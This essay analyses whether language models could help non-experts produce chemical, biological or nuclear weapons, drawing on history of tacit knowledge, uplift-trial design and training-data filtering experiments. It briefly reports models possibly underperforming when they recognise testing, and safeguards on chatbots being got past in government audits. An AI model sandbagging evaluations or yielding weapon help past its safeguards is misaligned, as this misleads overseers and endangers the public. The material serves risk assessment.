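# Whether AI systems could help a non-expert turn assembly instructions into a weapon recipe

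## The scenario and the three claims inside it

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and other output using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Companies sell them as general assistants, and people use them for tasks such as drafting letters, fixing software and diagnosing appliance faults. Because the models can help with so many tasks, developers, governments and outside researchers have also asked whether one could help someone build a weapon. Much of their work concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers released models with extra protections in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

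In one scenario, someone trains a model on ordinary assembly or manufacturing instructions that cover which panel goes where, which fastener holds it, and in what order. A non-expert, meaning someone without professional training in the field the weapon draws on, then asks the model for a weapon and gets a recipe. A recipe here means written steps complete and correct enough for a person to follow to a working result. For a device with parts, the non-expert might ask for a schematic, which is a drawing, circuit diagram or computer model that specifies the parts, dimensions and connections.

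Told quickly, this sounds like a single event. It contains three separate claims:

1. *Novelty*: the model can go from harmless instructions to a weapon design that its training text did not contain.
2. *Correctness*: the design is right, and nothing needed is missing from it.
3. *Execution*: a non-expert can carry out a correct design.

### Three things a model might do with a cabinet

The three claims need separate evidence because a model could do one of the tasks they describe well and another badly. Suppose, for example, that a model's training text included thousands of manuals for assembling flat-pack furniture. The model may reproduce the manual for a cabinet in the collection, which takes only memory. It may write a manual for a cabinet nobody has sold before, which has to account for facts about weight, clearance and order of assembly that the old manuals mostly leave unstated.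 Or it may help someone whose finished cabinet wobbles, by asking what moves when they push on it and working back to a loose joint. That requires diagnosing the problem from a partial description, given by someone who may be describing the wrong part.

Each of the three claims can likewise hold without the other two. A model might write a fluent manual for a new corner cabinet, but the door cannot open and the user could not have cut the panels anyway. Only novelty holds in that case. If the model copies a sound manual word for word for a reader who has never held a drill and who splits the side panel, only correctness holds. Only execution holds if the model garbles everything it writes but the user has steady hands and builds the cabinet from a good manual from the shop.

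The scenario as told needs all three at once, so its probability is a product:

$$P(\text{scenario}) = P(N)\times P(C\mid N)\times P(E\mid N, C)$$

where $N$, $C$ and $E$ stand for novelty, correctness and execution, and each later term assumes that the earlier ones hold. With invented values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 the product is 0.09. Near-certainty about novelty would still leave the whole unlikely.

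This account of the danger is incomplete in two ways. First, a design copied from the training text is as dangerous as a new one, so evidence that AI systems don't produce new designs would refute the scenario as told but leave much of the underlying worry intact. Second, errors can sometimes be corrected after the user has started following the instructions. Instructions with a mistake in step nine are not a recipe by the definition above, but a user who can describe the failure and get a correction may still finish. How much this helps depends on the task. The owner of a wobbling cabinet can see the problem and try again, but not every failed procedure allows both.

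### Why "trained on manuals" is ambiguous

A language model is a network of simple numerical units, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The weights come to encode patterns in the text without anyone writing them in as rules. These patterns range from spelling to the fact that a part has to be in place before anything can hang from it.

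Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Bengio and colleagues give the example of developers training a general model further on a large set of radiological images. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing weights, but the model normally keeps most of what it learned earlier. Fine-tuning on furniture manuals would probably teach a model the part names, numbered steps and terse style, and might make it better at putting operations in order.

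"A model trained on assembly instructions" could mean a model trained only on manuals or a commercial model with manuals added to its training. A model trained only on manuals would have to derive any weapon design from them, so it would provide a clear test of whether it could produce something new. It would also be a poor model, since furniture manuals contain very little chemistry, physics or ordinary prose. A commercial model's pre-training text comes from across the internet and includes textbooks, patents, technical papers, hobby forums and manuals, so a weapon design it produced could come from any of these. Developers can filter out documents that contain dangerous knowledge, but outsiders rarely know how thoroughly they did so.

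If a commercial model then produced a weapon design, the furniture manuals would be among the least likely sources. The model might have recalled the design, assembled it from several documents, or looked it up. Stewart (2024) points out in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* that models can draw on specialist documents while answering, as well as through fine-tuning. An experiment on novelty therefore has to control both what the model learned from and what it can consult. A striking answer from a commercial chatbot cannot show that a design is new, because nobody outside the company can say what was missing from the training text.

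### What a model can do and what its safeguards let through

Safeguards are the refusal training, input and output filters, and account checks that developers use to stop the models they sell from giving help they are able to give. A refusal is therefore evidence about a model's safeguards, but almost none about its ability. To measure ability, researchers run a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do, usually with safeguards reduced or removed. The model may give far more help in such a test than an ordinary customer could get.

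Both measurements matter, but for different users. Someone who uses a company's website faces safeguards, which don't always work. *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that in covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, safeguards triggered on all four platforms, but investigators still obtained usable information. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, can remove the safeguards, so the capability figure is the one that matters for that user.

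Low scores need more suspicion than high ones, because a model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability. The testers may have failed to draw out its full ability, or the model may have performed below its ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises this last possibility for trials that measure how much models help with biological tasks, because recent models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

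### Help compared with what

Uplift means how much better people do with a model than with a stated alternative, and that alternative is the baseline. It might be internet search, or a model already public. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the harmful kind as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. They express it as a ratio:

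$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

In the cabinet example, with invented numbers, 10 of 100 beginners with a search engine build a cabinet that stands, and 30 of 100 do with a new model, so $U = 3$. But if 25 of 100 succeed with last year's free model, the new model's uplift over that baseline is only 1.2. Both figures are correct. A developer deciding whether to release the new model might care about the 1.2, while a government asking what chatbots have changed since people had only search engines would want the 3.

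The ratio is a limited measure of danger because a rise from 1 success in 100 to 5 and a rise from 20 to 100 both give $U = 5$. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, $U$ becomes infinite because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, but in a small trial it could happen because a single person got lucky. Studies should therefore report the raw success rates alongside the ratio.

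The proposed design has three arms: people working with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-only arm is needed to tell whether participants contributed anything or simply handed in the model's output. This distinction matters greatly in the weapon scenario, because a model writing a good plan unaided bears on correctness, while a novice completing physical work with its help bears on execution.

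Organisations define "uplift" differently, so two reports can both find it and have measured different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several usages. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. Anthropic has a similar focus on CBRN but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it has, it meant improvement from one model version to the next, with no people involved.

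Safety policies have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold, which a model crosses if it gives "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a "non-subject matter expert" reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. The wording specifies a baseline, a kind of person and an outcome, which is more than many such statements do, but it doesn't specify how much uplift is material. "Non-expert" is also vague. A biology student and a person who studied no science after school might both qualify but would need different help, so a trial's result may not hold for non-experts unlike the people it recruited.

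### Why the class of weapon matters

A model can help only with obstacles that information can overcome, and the main obstacle differs by weapon. Hobbyists have shared files for printable firearms online for more than a decade. Where a working design is already public, it hardly matters whether a model can produce a new one, and a non-expert can already do a lot without AI. A model could still help by explaining the design or troubleshooting the build.

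Nuclear weapons lie near the other end. Stewart describes their production as a long series of industrial stages, each requiring its own scientific and engineering know-how. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, rates terrorist groups' chances of acquiring the necessary capabilities as low, but notes that a state sponsor could supply materials and expertise. Even a novel and correct schematic would leave most of the production problem unsolved, and a lone non-expert would still have no weapon.

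The argument about biological and chemical weapons is mostly about execution. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures are still barriers for novices. Part of the difficulty with procedures is tacit knowledge, skill gained by practice that is hard to put into words. An example from furniture assembly is knowing how far to turn a screw into chipboard before the hole strips, when the manual's only instruction is to tighten it. The size of the tacit knowledge barrier is disputed, and RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that safety assessments rely on it too heavily.

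A finding about one class therefore does not carry over to another. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that measured uplift differed across the four CBRN domains even for a single model.

Stewart lists five ways a model might contribute, which concern different claims. He expects brainstorming a production process to add little, because it mostly repackages what books and websites hold. Designing parts concerns novelty and correctness, while writing simulation code concerns correctness because it could help a user check a design. Technical assistance with a step that has gone wrong concerns execution. So does sending a part straight to a manufacturing service, since a machine shop's skill would then replace the user's own. Stewart judged in February 2024 that language models appeared incapable of functional engineering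 designs, but that judgement is now more than two years old and is of historical interest.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

No single test covers all of this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) distinguishes benchmarks, uplift studies and incident reports. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that researchers can run cheaply on many models, uplift studies compare people with and without AI, and incident reports document real events in which an AI system played a part. Even within biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found no one evaluation that could serve as the standard indicator of risk.

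Researchers also cannot simply ask volunteers to make a weapon. Law, treaties and ethics push them towards using a proxy, which is a harmless task that needs similar skills. Success on the proxy may not predict success on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to check proxies against other, similar tasks first, and suggest as a minimum that a proxy explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks ($R^2 > 0.25$). This is a modest threshold, since a proxy could meet it and leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

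| Kind of evidence | Claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case history of past weapon efforts | Execution: how far written instructions carried people | What a model would have changed |
| Training experiments with controlled text | Novelty | Whether a person could use the output |
| Engineering tests of drawings, circuits and computer models | Correctness, and novelty if the task is new to the model | Whether a non-expert could build the result |
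| Written tests of technical know-how | Correctness, one piece at a time | Whether the pieces add up to a recipe |
| Trials in which non-experts write plans | Correctness of plans made with a model, against a baseline | Whether anyone could carry the plan out |
| Trials in which novices do laboratory work | Execution, on a proxy task | Whether the result transfers to a weapon |
| Audits of public chatbots | What safeguards let through, and correctness if experts check it | Uplift, unless the audit includes a baseline |
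| Documented real cases | Execution, and sometimes correctness | What the person would have managed without the model |

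## How much of a weapon is in the instructions: arguments and case history

The claim about execution has the longest record of the three. States and terrorist groups were trying to build weapons from written designs decades before language models existed, and most scholars who studied those efforts concluded that the designs were the smaller part of the job. If they are right, a model that only supplies better instructions adds little. But if what the builders lacked was mostly knowledge that could have been written down but wasn't, a model might supply that too, and the earlier cases would be a poor guide to what someone could do with its help.

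### Why a good design may not be enough

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, from tacit knowledge, which stays with the people who have it. They argue that if a generation of weapon designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and a later programme would have to do something closer to inventing them again than to copying them.

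The best evidence in MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* comes from attempts to copy the American bomb. By their account, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of a bomb in June 1945. The Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, although Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even with scientists who had worked on the original. If a design supplied most of what is needed to build a weapon, both copies should have taken much less time.

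The four years in the Soviet comparison reflect industrial effort as well as missing skill because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the country had to build a nuclear industry after a devastating war. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes a case with no such gap in resources. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, whose designers had all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. This case doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge either, because the new laboratory was attempting designs quite unlike the old ones.

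Dennis draws a more modest conclusion than "uninvention", that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves found nothing to rule out people making a crude device fairly quickly if they were willing to take short cuts. The nuclear record therefore better supports the claim that missing tacit knowledge delays a programme than the claim that it makes one impossible. A state can absorb four extra years, but the same delay may stop a lone non-expert, who could run out of money or patience long before then.

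The argument is stronger for biological weapons, and the main examples again involve professionals. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes two Soviet weapons that one Russian institute designed and other facilities had to produce. The facilities received extensive protocols and samples, but their staff could not produce the weapons without the designers' help on site. At Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the anthrax weapon took five years. A team from the original institute had to work there alongside the local staff to fill the gaps in their knowledge, and adapting the process to the site took three more years.

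She attributes the delay to the need for tacit knowledge, which is held by individuals, teams and organisations. Some personal skill is unconscious, so a scientist may not know which of her habits make an experiment work. Teams have communal knowledge that no single member fully holds, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have their own working practices, which can help or hinder learning. On this account, a person working alone with a chatbot would need more than tips, because they have no team or organisation to learn from.

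Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* discusses a 2002 experiment in which virologists in New York State made a synthetic poliovirus with commercially available materials. Its open publication raised fears that terrorists could repeat it. Vogel reports that people who tried to replicate the experiment failed even with free access to materials and written protocols, because it depended on a trained sense of what to look for. Poliovirus specialists also found this skill hard to acquire. According to NC State, which publicised her research, her interviews also showed that experienced specialists often had trouble replicating published findings in their own fields.

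### Brent and McKelvey's reply

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argue that current safety assessments underestimate the risk because they wrongly assume that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge, and because they use benchmarks that poorly represent what a motivated person would need.

According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on Brent and McKelvey's work, their argument starts from the definition that knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. They then divide the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and argue that a model could give verbal guidance on each.

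The chipboard screw illustrates their point. An experienced carpenter could have told the beginner to stop when the head is flush and the resistance suddenly rises. The manual's author could have written that down but left it out, and a model trained on enough carpentry forums could supply it. The beginner would still have to learn to recognise the rise in resistance by feel, and may ruin a few holes while learning. Brent and McKelvey's opponents think a great deal of laboratory work must also be learned through practice and failed attempts.

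One case cited as evidence that written instructions can take a non-expert a long way is that of a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb without formal scientific training, relying heavily on the internet. He went all the way from idea to use. According to the commentary, his notes record repeated troubleshooting and choices that written instructions had not settled. He seems to have acquired some tacit knowledge through practice, which suggests that persistence can overcome the barrier even without a teacher.

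Brent and McKelvey assert that his operations were easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. The case's relevance to biology depends heavily on that comparison, but complexity may be the wrong thing to compare. A short procedure whose mistakes stay hidden until the end can be harder for a beginner than a long one in which each mistake is obvious. The case also comes from a biased sample, because researchers write about the man who succeeded and nobody keeps a list of the people who read the same kind of material and gave up.

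Their second set of evidence comes from dialogues with three models released in 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). According to RAND, which published the final version in December 2025, the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus, a test case that the two researchers consider applicable to other viruses. If their assessment is right, the dialogues are evidence that the models can guide someone correctly through that task, but they do not show that a non-expert could carry it out. In Vogel's example, which also involved poliovirus, people with written protocols failed.

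One important difference between a model and a protocol is that the user can tell the model what went wrong and ask again. Ouagrham-Gormley answers that non-experts cannot tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, and that even error-free advice is still explicit information, which does not give anyone manual skill. Her first point is strong against a single reply from a model, but weaker where the user can see the advice fail and has the means to try again, as with the wobbling cabinet.

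### What the two sides actually disagree about

Part of the disagreement is over what "tacit knowledge" means. If it means whatever nobody can articulate, then any tip a model gives was never tacit, and Brent and McKelvey can shrink the category one tip at a time. Ouagrham-Gormley objects to this reasoning. She accepts that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit when scientists work side by side and talk, but denies that the rest is of the same kind. The remaining factual question is how much of the knowledge a given task requires can be put into words.

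*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) more usefully divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is bodily skill, such as muscle memory for handling a laboratory tool, and a text assistant may do little to supply it. "Weak" knowledge consists of adjustments that people could describe but rarely document. "Communal" knowledge comes from combining several fields of expertise. According to the paper, assistants could lower the weak and communal barriers. Ouagrham-Gormley would dispute the claim about communal knowledge, because she holds that it grows out of a particular team's work together and is more than the sum of its members' specialities.

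OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whose answers were meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. These results support Brent and McKelvey on weak tacit knowledge, since the models know much of what practitioners supposedly learn only by doing. But the test cannot measure somatic skill at all, because its answers are limited to what somebody has already put into words.

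The boundary also moves without AI. Dennis cites the polymerase chain reaction, a standard method for copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into equipment, and users now need training on a machine. An experiment that skilled people failed at in 2002 may therefore overstate the obstacle in 2026, although other techniques have not necessarily become routine.

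The direct way to settle the question is to give novices written instructions and watch them work, as researchers did in a 2025 laboratory trial. Before that, both sides argued largely from history.

### Two cases that people cite for opposite conclusions

The first case is the Nth Country Experiment, a secret study that the Livermore laboratory in the United States ran from 1964 to 1967 to find out whether a small country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the participants as three postdoctoral physicists whom the laboratory chose because they knew nothing about weapon design. They could use only unclassified sources, and they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Nobody built the device, so the study's cost doesn't indicate much about what a weapon would have cost.

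This supports Brent and McKelvey on one point. Dennis reports that American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people with that level of judgement. Three newcomers produced a credible design without that judgement, so open literature and general training in physics could replace a lot of specialised experience for a crude weapon.

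The experiment is much weaker evidence about production, because it stopped where MacKenzie and Spinardi's engineering problems begin. Its participants were also newly qualified physicists who could recognise a wrong equation, so they were hardly non-experts in the sense of the scenario. The result also makes novelty look less important for nuclear weapons, because capable people could work out a design from public sources sixty years ago and the number of nuclear states has stayed small. Material, industry and political decisions explain more of that small number than any shortage of designs.

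The case of Aum Shinrikyo seems to support the opposite view. This Japanese cult had money, premises and members with scientific training, but its repeated attempts to attack people with biological agents in the first half of the 1990s caused no known deaths. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the cult faced the same constraints as state programmes, which came from the organisation of work, management and social environment. Secrecy makes these constraints worse by restricting how knowledge spreads inside a group. She adds in her later article that fear of inspection or police activity led programmes, including Aum's, to interrupt their work and sometimes to move equipment or destroy stocks.

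Staff and funds were not enough, so the sceptics have a point. But the failure had too many possible causes to show that the decisive one was a lack of skill that can't be put into words. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* takes the same history as a warning and suggests that Endo, the cult's biologist, might have succeeded with an AI assistant to tailor instructions and help with troubleshooting. This conjecture is plausible if a knowledgeable colleague could have diagnosed his mistakes from a description, but much less so if the trouble lay in haste, secrecy and bad management.

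Bad organisation alone cannot explain why Aum's biological weapons programme failed. Under the same leadership, and with the same secrecy and funds, the cult produced a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The difference suggests that something in the biological work was harder for these particular people. The case does not show whether an AI model could have explained it to them.

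### A sceptical review and what came after it

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (first posted in 2024, revised in June 2025), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the AI evidence and found it limited. They identified four early studies of whether language models helped people plan a biological attack or gather information for one. Only three of these compared the models with internet access. Two found no statistically significant gain, and the third, by Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge its significance. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but said it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility for later ones.

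The verdict was reasonable, but part of it claimed too much. A small study can miss a real effect, so a non-significant result doesn't rule one out. In its own summary table, the review also reports that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, although it marks the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. It was fair to conclude that these studies provided no good evidence of uplift, but they didn't provide good evidence that uplift was absent.

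Peppin and colleagues' more durable argument is that the studies left out the later stages. Information is usually an early part of a long chain that also includes materials, facilities and practical work, and they knew of no experiment linking help with information to success further along. They asked researchers to analyse the whole chain. Ouagrham-Gormley makes the same demand on historical grounds, arguing that a biological agent is not yet a weapon and that each further stage requires different skills and can ruin what came before.

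The evidence on models has since changed. The revised review mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's deep research system, both from early 2025, but it had no laboratory trial with novices to draw on. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems matched or exceeded experts on many benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that AI agents could operate biological software and laboratory equipment. The review therefore describes the capabilities of older models, but its point about the chain still holds. Bengio and colleagues still find substantial uncertainty about the real risk, partly because of material barriers.

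Experts who considered all the stages came to a similar view. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year interviewing and surveying specialists on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, then held an expert workshop. They describe the effect of AI so far as evolution, with gains in efficiency but many physical hurdles still in place. They deliberately favoured specialists who advise governments because they considered much of the literature speculative. Their findings are informed opinion about the next five to ten years and, like all such opinion, are limited because nobody observed a person using a model.

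### Small help at every stage

An example with invented numbers shows why the whole chain matters. Suppose a project has five stages, a person has a 0.3 chance of completing each, and the stages are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. The chance of finishing is then the product of the five chances, just as we multiplied the chances for the three claims.

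| Invented situation | Calculation | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| No help | $0.3^5$ | 0.24% |
| Excellent help with one stage | $0.9 \times 0.3^4$ | 0.73% |
| Perfect help with one stage | $1 \times 0.3^4$ | 0.81% |
| Modest help with all five | $0.45^5$ | 1.8% |

Suppose a project has five independent stages, each with a 0.3 chance of success. Excellent help that triples the chance of success at one stage triples the chance of finishing, but modest help that raises it 1.5-fold at every stage multiplies the chance of finishing by about 7.6 ($1.5^5 \approx 7.6$). Because a probability cannot exceed 1, even perfect help with a single stage can multiply the chance of finishing by at most 3.3. Raising every stage from 0.3 to just over 0.38 would achieve the same.

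An evaluation that looks only for one spectacular answer could therefore miss the more important kind of help. A model that is somewhat more useful than a search engine at every stage might never produce an alarming transcript. The same arithmetic also gives reason not to be too alarmed, since 98.2% of attempts in the last row still fail. And if the chance of success at any one stage stays at zero, perhaps because the person cannot get the materials, the overall chance is zero however much the model helps with the other stages.

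Independence is the doubtful assumption. People differ in skill and persistence, and these affect every stage at once. Suppose that a quarter of people have a 0.9 chance at each stage and the rest have 0.1. The average at any stage is still 0.3, but the chance that a randomly chosen person finishes is now

$$0.25 \times 0.9^5 + 0.75 \times 0.1^5 \approx 14.8\%$$

which is about 60 times the figure in the first row. Almost all of it comes from the capable quarter. If a model doubled the weaker group's chance at every stage, to 0.2, the average per stage would rise to 0.375 and the overall figure would hardly move. An average uplift score can thus look impressive while helping mainly people who would still fail, or look small while helping the few who were already close.

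Three independent tries at each stage would raise the chance of success per stage from 0.3 to about 0.66, and the chance of finishing to about 12%. Real tries take time and money, and they are not independent if the person keeps making the same mistake, which may be part of what happened to Aum. A troubleshooting assistant could matter most here, by making the second try different from the first. But someone who relies on one model throughout may also carry a single misconception from the first stage to the last, with each stage appearing to succeed until the end.

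## Training experiments: whether a model can produce what its training text left out

In the scenario, the model learned from harmless instructions, so it would have to work out the dangerous part itself. Researchers can test whether a model can do this (the novelty claim) by controlling what it reads in training. They can train it on scattered clues to a fact that no document states, then ask for the fact. They can also remove a subject from the training text and measure what the model still knows about it.

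### Four routes to an answer

Suppose someone asks a model for instructions for a corner cabinet and gets good ones. The model could have arrived at them in four ways:

- *Recall*: the training text contained instructions for that cabinet, and the model reproduces them, perhaps reworded.
- *Recombination*: one manual explained the hinge and another explained the angled shelf, and the model joins the two.
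- *Inference*: no manual gives the load that a chipboard shelf can bear, but thousands of them call for more brackets on longer shelves, and the model derives the limit from the pattern.
- *Supplied documents*: the user pastes the manual into the prompt, or the model finds it with a search tool, and the model explains what it has been given.

Only recombination and inference produce a design that nobody had written down, but all four can look the same to the user, and recall is easy to mistake for something cleverer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an early case. The developers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, trained it on English documents and found that it knew some basic French. It had learned this from short French quotations in a few of the documents. Anyone who did not know about the quotations might have concluded that the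 model had worked out French by itself.

### Inferring a city from its distances

The best-known test of inference, now rather old, is *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether a model could rebuild a dangerous fact from hints in other documents after the fact itself was deleted from the training text, using cities as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous fact.

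The researchers picked Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a meaningless label such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 short questions and answers, each giving the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and another place, usually a city with its ordinary name. They used only named cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a close neighbour would not reveal which city the label stood for, and added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances. The training examples contained no other information about the labelled cities, including their names and countries.

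Taken together, though, the examples settle the matter. A distance of 11,800 km from Santiago puts the city somewhere on a large circle around Santiago. A second distance usually leaves two candidate points, and a third picks one of them. Someone with hundreds of slightly wrong distances would look for the point that fits them best:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z} \sum_i \left(d(z, c_i) - d_i\right)^2$$

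Here $d_i$ is the stated distance to the known city $c_i$, and $d(z, c_i)$ is the true distance from a candidate point $z$ to $c_i$. The training only adjusted the model's weights so that it predicted the answers better, without giving it this formula.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model which city a label stood for, with none of the training examples in the prompt and no chance to write out its reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also use what it had inferred to pick a common local food from five options, giving the right one a probability of 57%. The wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

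Fine-tuning also worked better than putting the examples in the prompt. When Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 examples in the prompt, it did no better than its comparison score. So the fine-tuned model had probably learned the locations during training rather than working them out when asked.

The model's failures are more relevant to weapons than its 56% score. That score comes from five famous cities, which the team chose because obscure ones had not worked. If the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even when the training examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town.

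Another problem with applying this result to dangerous knowledge is that the city task doesn't test whether a model can build a design missing from its training text. GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris in pre-training, including its location, country and food, so it only had to infer that an unfamiliar label referred to Paris. If a weapon design were missing from the training text, the model couldn't match the clues to something it had already learned and would have to build the design itself.

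Another of their tasks, which comes a little closer, showed the model inputs and outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions. The model could afterwards write down the definitions of most of them, though it struggled with the more complicated ones. These definitions were less clearly labels for something it had already met under another name, but they were very short. When the model had to apply one learned function to the result of another, it beat the comparison score by only 6%, and building a device requires a great many such combinations.

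Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to show this ability where it would matter for safety. They found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, which suggests the ability may improve as models do. Both models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the city task on a 2026 model.

### Later work on chaining facts

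Later papers mostly agree that single inferences are easier for models than chains of them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models got steadily better with size at drawing a conclusion from a fact in their training text, but still struggled to link several such facts in series. If a design depended on ten inferred facts and the model had an independent 56% chance of getting each one right, it would get all ten right in about 0.3% of attempts. The 56% comes from a task that involved naming cities, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly the chance of success falls as inferences are added.

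That weakness may matter less than it used to. The city experiment did not let the model reason in writing, because the researchers wanted to test what it had learned without doing so. Current models often reason at length in writing before they answer. A model that can't link two facts in one silent step may still write down each fact and then draw the conclusion. It would still need to have both facts, however, and written reasoning does not add a missing measurement or an unreported experimental result to its weights.

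Other follow-ups found that a small amount of fine-tuning can have surprisingly wide effects. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they later addressed the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews odder cases. In one, researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it then behaved in general as if it were the nineteenth century.

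Fine-tuning made these models do things that its examples never showed, but it did so by changing which of their existing abilities they used. The first model could already write German, and the second had already learned from plenty of nineteenth-century prose. Fine-tuning on furniture manuals might likewise make a model answer every question in numbered steps, but these experiments give no reason to expect the model to learn chemistry from the manuals.

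### Removing a subject and looking for what is left

Researchers who filter training data test this by removing documents on a subject and measuring how the model's scores change. If models can readily infer the missing material from related text, their scores should drop only slightly.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed documents related to biological threats from some models' training text and left one model's text unfiltered. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so any difference between them should come from the content of the text. The strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect vocabulary. A milder version passed those documents to a second program, which restored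 the harmless ones.

They then gave the models a hazardous-knowledge benchmark, a set of questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%. Some questions can be answered from the wording of the options alone, and picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so the team removed the questions that other models could guess this way. In a second, harder version, the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives.

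| Training text used by O'Brien and colleagues | Documents removed, main stage / final stage | Hazardous knowledge, options visible | Hazardous knowledge, options hidden | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 8.4% / 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then the milder one | 8.4% / 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

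Filtering lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing when the answer options were hidden, but the scores stayed about ten points above that level when the options were visible. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can still exploit patterns in multiple-choice questions, which would make the hidden-option score the better measure of what the models know. Filtering barely changed the models' general scores.

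The filtered models were trained on more than nine tenths of the documents, but showed no sign on the harder test of having reconstructed the missing part. Fine-tuning them on harmless text from Wikipedia did not change their hazardous-knowledge scores. Even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science, they remained well short of what one would expect if the knowledge had merely been hidden.

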